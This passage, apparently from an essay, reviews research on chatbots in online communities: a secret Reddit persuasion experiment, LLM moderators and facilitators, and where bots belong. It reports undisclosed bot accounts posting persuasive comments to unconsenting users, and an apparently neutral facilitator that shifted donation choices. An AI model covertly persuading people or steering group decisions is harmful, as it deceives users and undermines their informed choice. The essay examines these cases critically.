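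None of these accounts measures how many members the comments hurt, so "minimal" is an opinion. But the objection to the experiment doesn't depend on that number. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), points out that people in a study have to be informed of its risks even when they are low.

The best defense of the secrecy is that people who knew about the bots would have behaved differently. But the researchers could have asked the moderators, who say they are glad to help researchers who approach them first. A reader of Retraction Watch suggested asking members in advance, in general terms, whether they would accept some deception for research. The members would probably have said no, but as the reader noted, expecting a refusal doesn't excuse researchers from asking.

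CASS, the pregnancy forum's bot, was also undisclosed during its trial. Its replies were kinder and its purpose more helpful, but the forum's members had no more chance to refuse.

### A bot that adds missing arguments

Another team at the University of Zurich studied a bot in a debate in a more acceptable way, by recruiting people in the UK to talk in a chatroom built for research. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two randomized trials, with 1,786 and 2,611 people. The team registered its hypotheses beforehand and ran the second trial in December 2024, while the secret accounts were active on Reddit.

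Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, an LLM compared the conversation with a list of arguments compiled from a survey of 66 experts and picked a missing argument at random. The bot, called Alex, then asked whether the group had considered it. Different groups saw Alex under different labels, and some had no bot.

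| How the bot appeared | Arguments per group, first trial | Arguments per group, second trial |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| "Alex" | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| "Alex (Moderator)" | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| "Alex (AI Participant)" | Not tested | 16.4 |
| "Alex (AI Moderator)" | Not tested | 16.6 |

Vuk and colleagues found that people in groups with a moderator bot made roughly 8% to 13% more distinct arguments than those in groups without one, not counting the bot's own messages. That is a difference of 0.8 to 2 arguments per group. The bot supplied up to three arguments per discussion, so people may mostly have been repeating or answering its suggestions. Even so, they discussed points they would otherwise have missed.

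Labeling the bot as AI made no significant difference, though groups whose moderator had the label averaged 0.8 fewer arguments than groups whose moderator did not. This is encouraging for operators who want to disclose that a bot is AI, but the trial does not rule out drawbacks to labeling.

The bot did not make participation more equal. In the second trial, people in groups with a bot felt that opportunities to contribute were less equal, and most versions of the bot made the discussion seem less representative. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's arguments did not always fit the conversation and may have felt like intrusions.

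### LLM facilitators

A facilitator helps a group discuss something without making the decision for it. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three people a hiring task in which each person had information the others lacked. In some groups, an LLM facilitator that didn't know the right answer summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members and challenged early agreement. All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups without the facilitator (32.6%) and in 26 of 46 with it (56.5%). The result was the same whether the LLM addressed the whole group or messaged each member privately.

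This is a large improvement, but the task suited the facilitator because it had a correct answer that nobody could find alone. Few decisions in a Discord server have such an answer. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) used a question of values instead. In two studies with 879 people, groups of three discussed how to divide real donations among charities. Facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed by the end. People still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, although the balance of who spoke had not changed.

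The facilitators also changed where the money went. With one version, the Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower than without a facilitator. Parisi and colleagues think this happened partly because the LLM repeated unusual proposals in its summaries, which made them seem more important. They had not planned this analysis, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but a facilitator that looks neutral may still influence a vote.

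People's opinions of a bot are weak evidence that it helps. In a survey reported in *GroupGPT* (Shen et al., 2026), more than 70% of users found a group-chat assistant's contributions helpful and only 9% felt any discomfort. Those figures show that most users liked the assistant, but not that their conversations improved.

LLMs also tend to interrupt too much. *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026) showed discussion excerpts to ten people with relevant research experience and to six open-source LLMs. The LLMs were much more likely to intervene, although newer models may intervene less. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), an LLM developed its own rules for facilitating from earlier conversations. It then took about 25% fewer turns than AI facilitators with handwritten instructions had taken in an earlier stage of the study,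 and its 154 groups reported less friction. Because the comparison groups all had an AI facilitator, the study does not show that having a quieter bot is better than having no bot.

All these experiments brought paid strangers together for short tasks. They show that a bot can improve a discussion, but not whether it makes a community better after six months. They also provide little evidence about characters like Catherine, whose main benefit is fun. That is a real benefit to people who want it, and on a gaming server it may well justify an occasional bad joke. In a bereavement group, a mistake could do more damage, and there is less evidence that a bot helps. The claim that the benefits are too small is therefore plausible for some communities and wrong for others.

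### Safer alternatives

The private facilitator in Córdova and colleagues' trial could help a group without posting in front of everyone. But people liked it less than the shared one, and some disliked that it sent each member different messages. Private messages also can't be seen by other members, who might otherwise notice a mistake.

Another option is for a person to send the reply and use AI only to help write it. *PeerPen* (2026) tested this in mental health peer support. Participants valued the writing help, but one said that receiving an AI-generated comment would be "a violation of trust". Having a person send the reply therefore does not solve the problem if the recipient wanted that person's own words.

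Stored answers are a good substitute for a chatbot when members need facts, and another person, if available, is often better company. Neither can replace a chatbot character whose appeal is that it might say anything. The claim that safer alternatives exist is strongest for support groups and weakest for entertainment, so it does not justify banning bots from every community.

### Four positions on where bots belong

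Some people would keep bots out of spaces built on lived experience. Their best argument is that better models would not solve the problem. In a group for widows, even a bot that made no factual errors would not have lost a husband. If it claimed that it had, it would be deceiving the group, and if it admitted that it had not, it could not offer what many members came for. But the boundary is hard to draw, because members of a parenting forum discuss both miscarriage and car seats. Keeping bots out may also leave someone who posts at 3 a.m. without an answer.

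A second view is that a bot is acceptable wherever a community has chosen it and somebody supervises it. People who know the group can recognize a cruel joke that a filter would miss, and they can turn the bot off. BabyBot's record supports this approach, though hardly anyone tested its safeguards. The drawback is the labor, since a volunteer cannot watch a busy channel all day and nobody can supervise every thread on a large platform.

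Supporters of member control would go further and let members design and govern the bot. The people who bear the risk would then decide the bot's purpose and could change it as the community changed. Botender shows that small groups can do this. However, software generated most of the test cases they saved, and it might steer their decisions as Parisi and colleagues' facilitators did. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) warns that when AI enforces a community's rules, moderators may over time lose the expertise they gained by applying the rules themselves, and may reword the rules to suit the software. Members can also use their power to exclude people, so anyone they outvote needs a way to avoid the bot.

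The most permissive position leaves the choice to informed adults. Adults choose their own games, friends and risks, and it is condescending to forbid them a character they enjoy because someone else might enjoy it too much. To be informed, they need to know that the character is a bot, who runs it and what it stores. This argument is hard to rebut for a private app. In a shared channel, one adult's choice also exposes other people to the bot, so the position is defensible there only if they have all opted in.

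Applied to three kinds of community, the positions would permit the following:

| Position | Gaming server | Bereavement group | Public feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bots where lived experience matters | Yes | No, except stored practical information | Yes, but not in replies to personal stories |
| Chosen and supervised bots only | Yes, while a moderator is on duty | Only if the group asks for it and someone reads each reply first | No, because nobody can supervise it all |
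| Members design and govern the bot | Yes, on terms members set | Only if members want it, with a way to opt out | No, unless users gain real control over it |
| Informed adults choose | Yes, in an adults-only channel | Yes, in a separate channel for adults who opt in | Only for adults who turn it on, with replies hidden from others |

The bereavement group is the hardest case. Suppose a widower wants to talk to a bot at night and most other members find the idea upsetting. If they ban it, he may use a private companion app, where nobody in the group would notice if he got worse. If they allow it in the main channel, other mourners will have to read its messages of sympathy. A separate channel would spare them that, but somebody would still have to monitor his conversations with the bot. If no volunteer can, the group should refuse the bot and try to find a person willing to talk to him at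 night.
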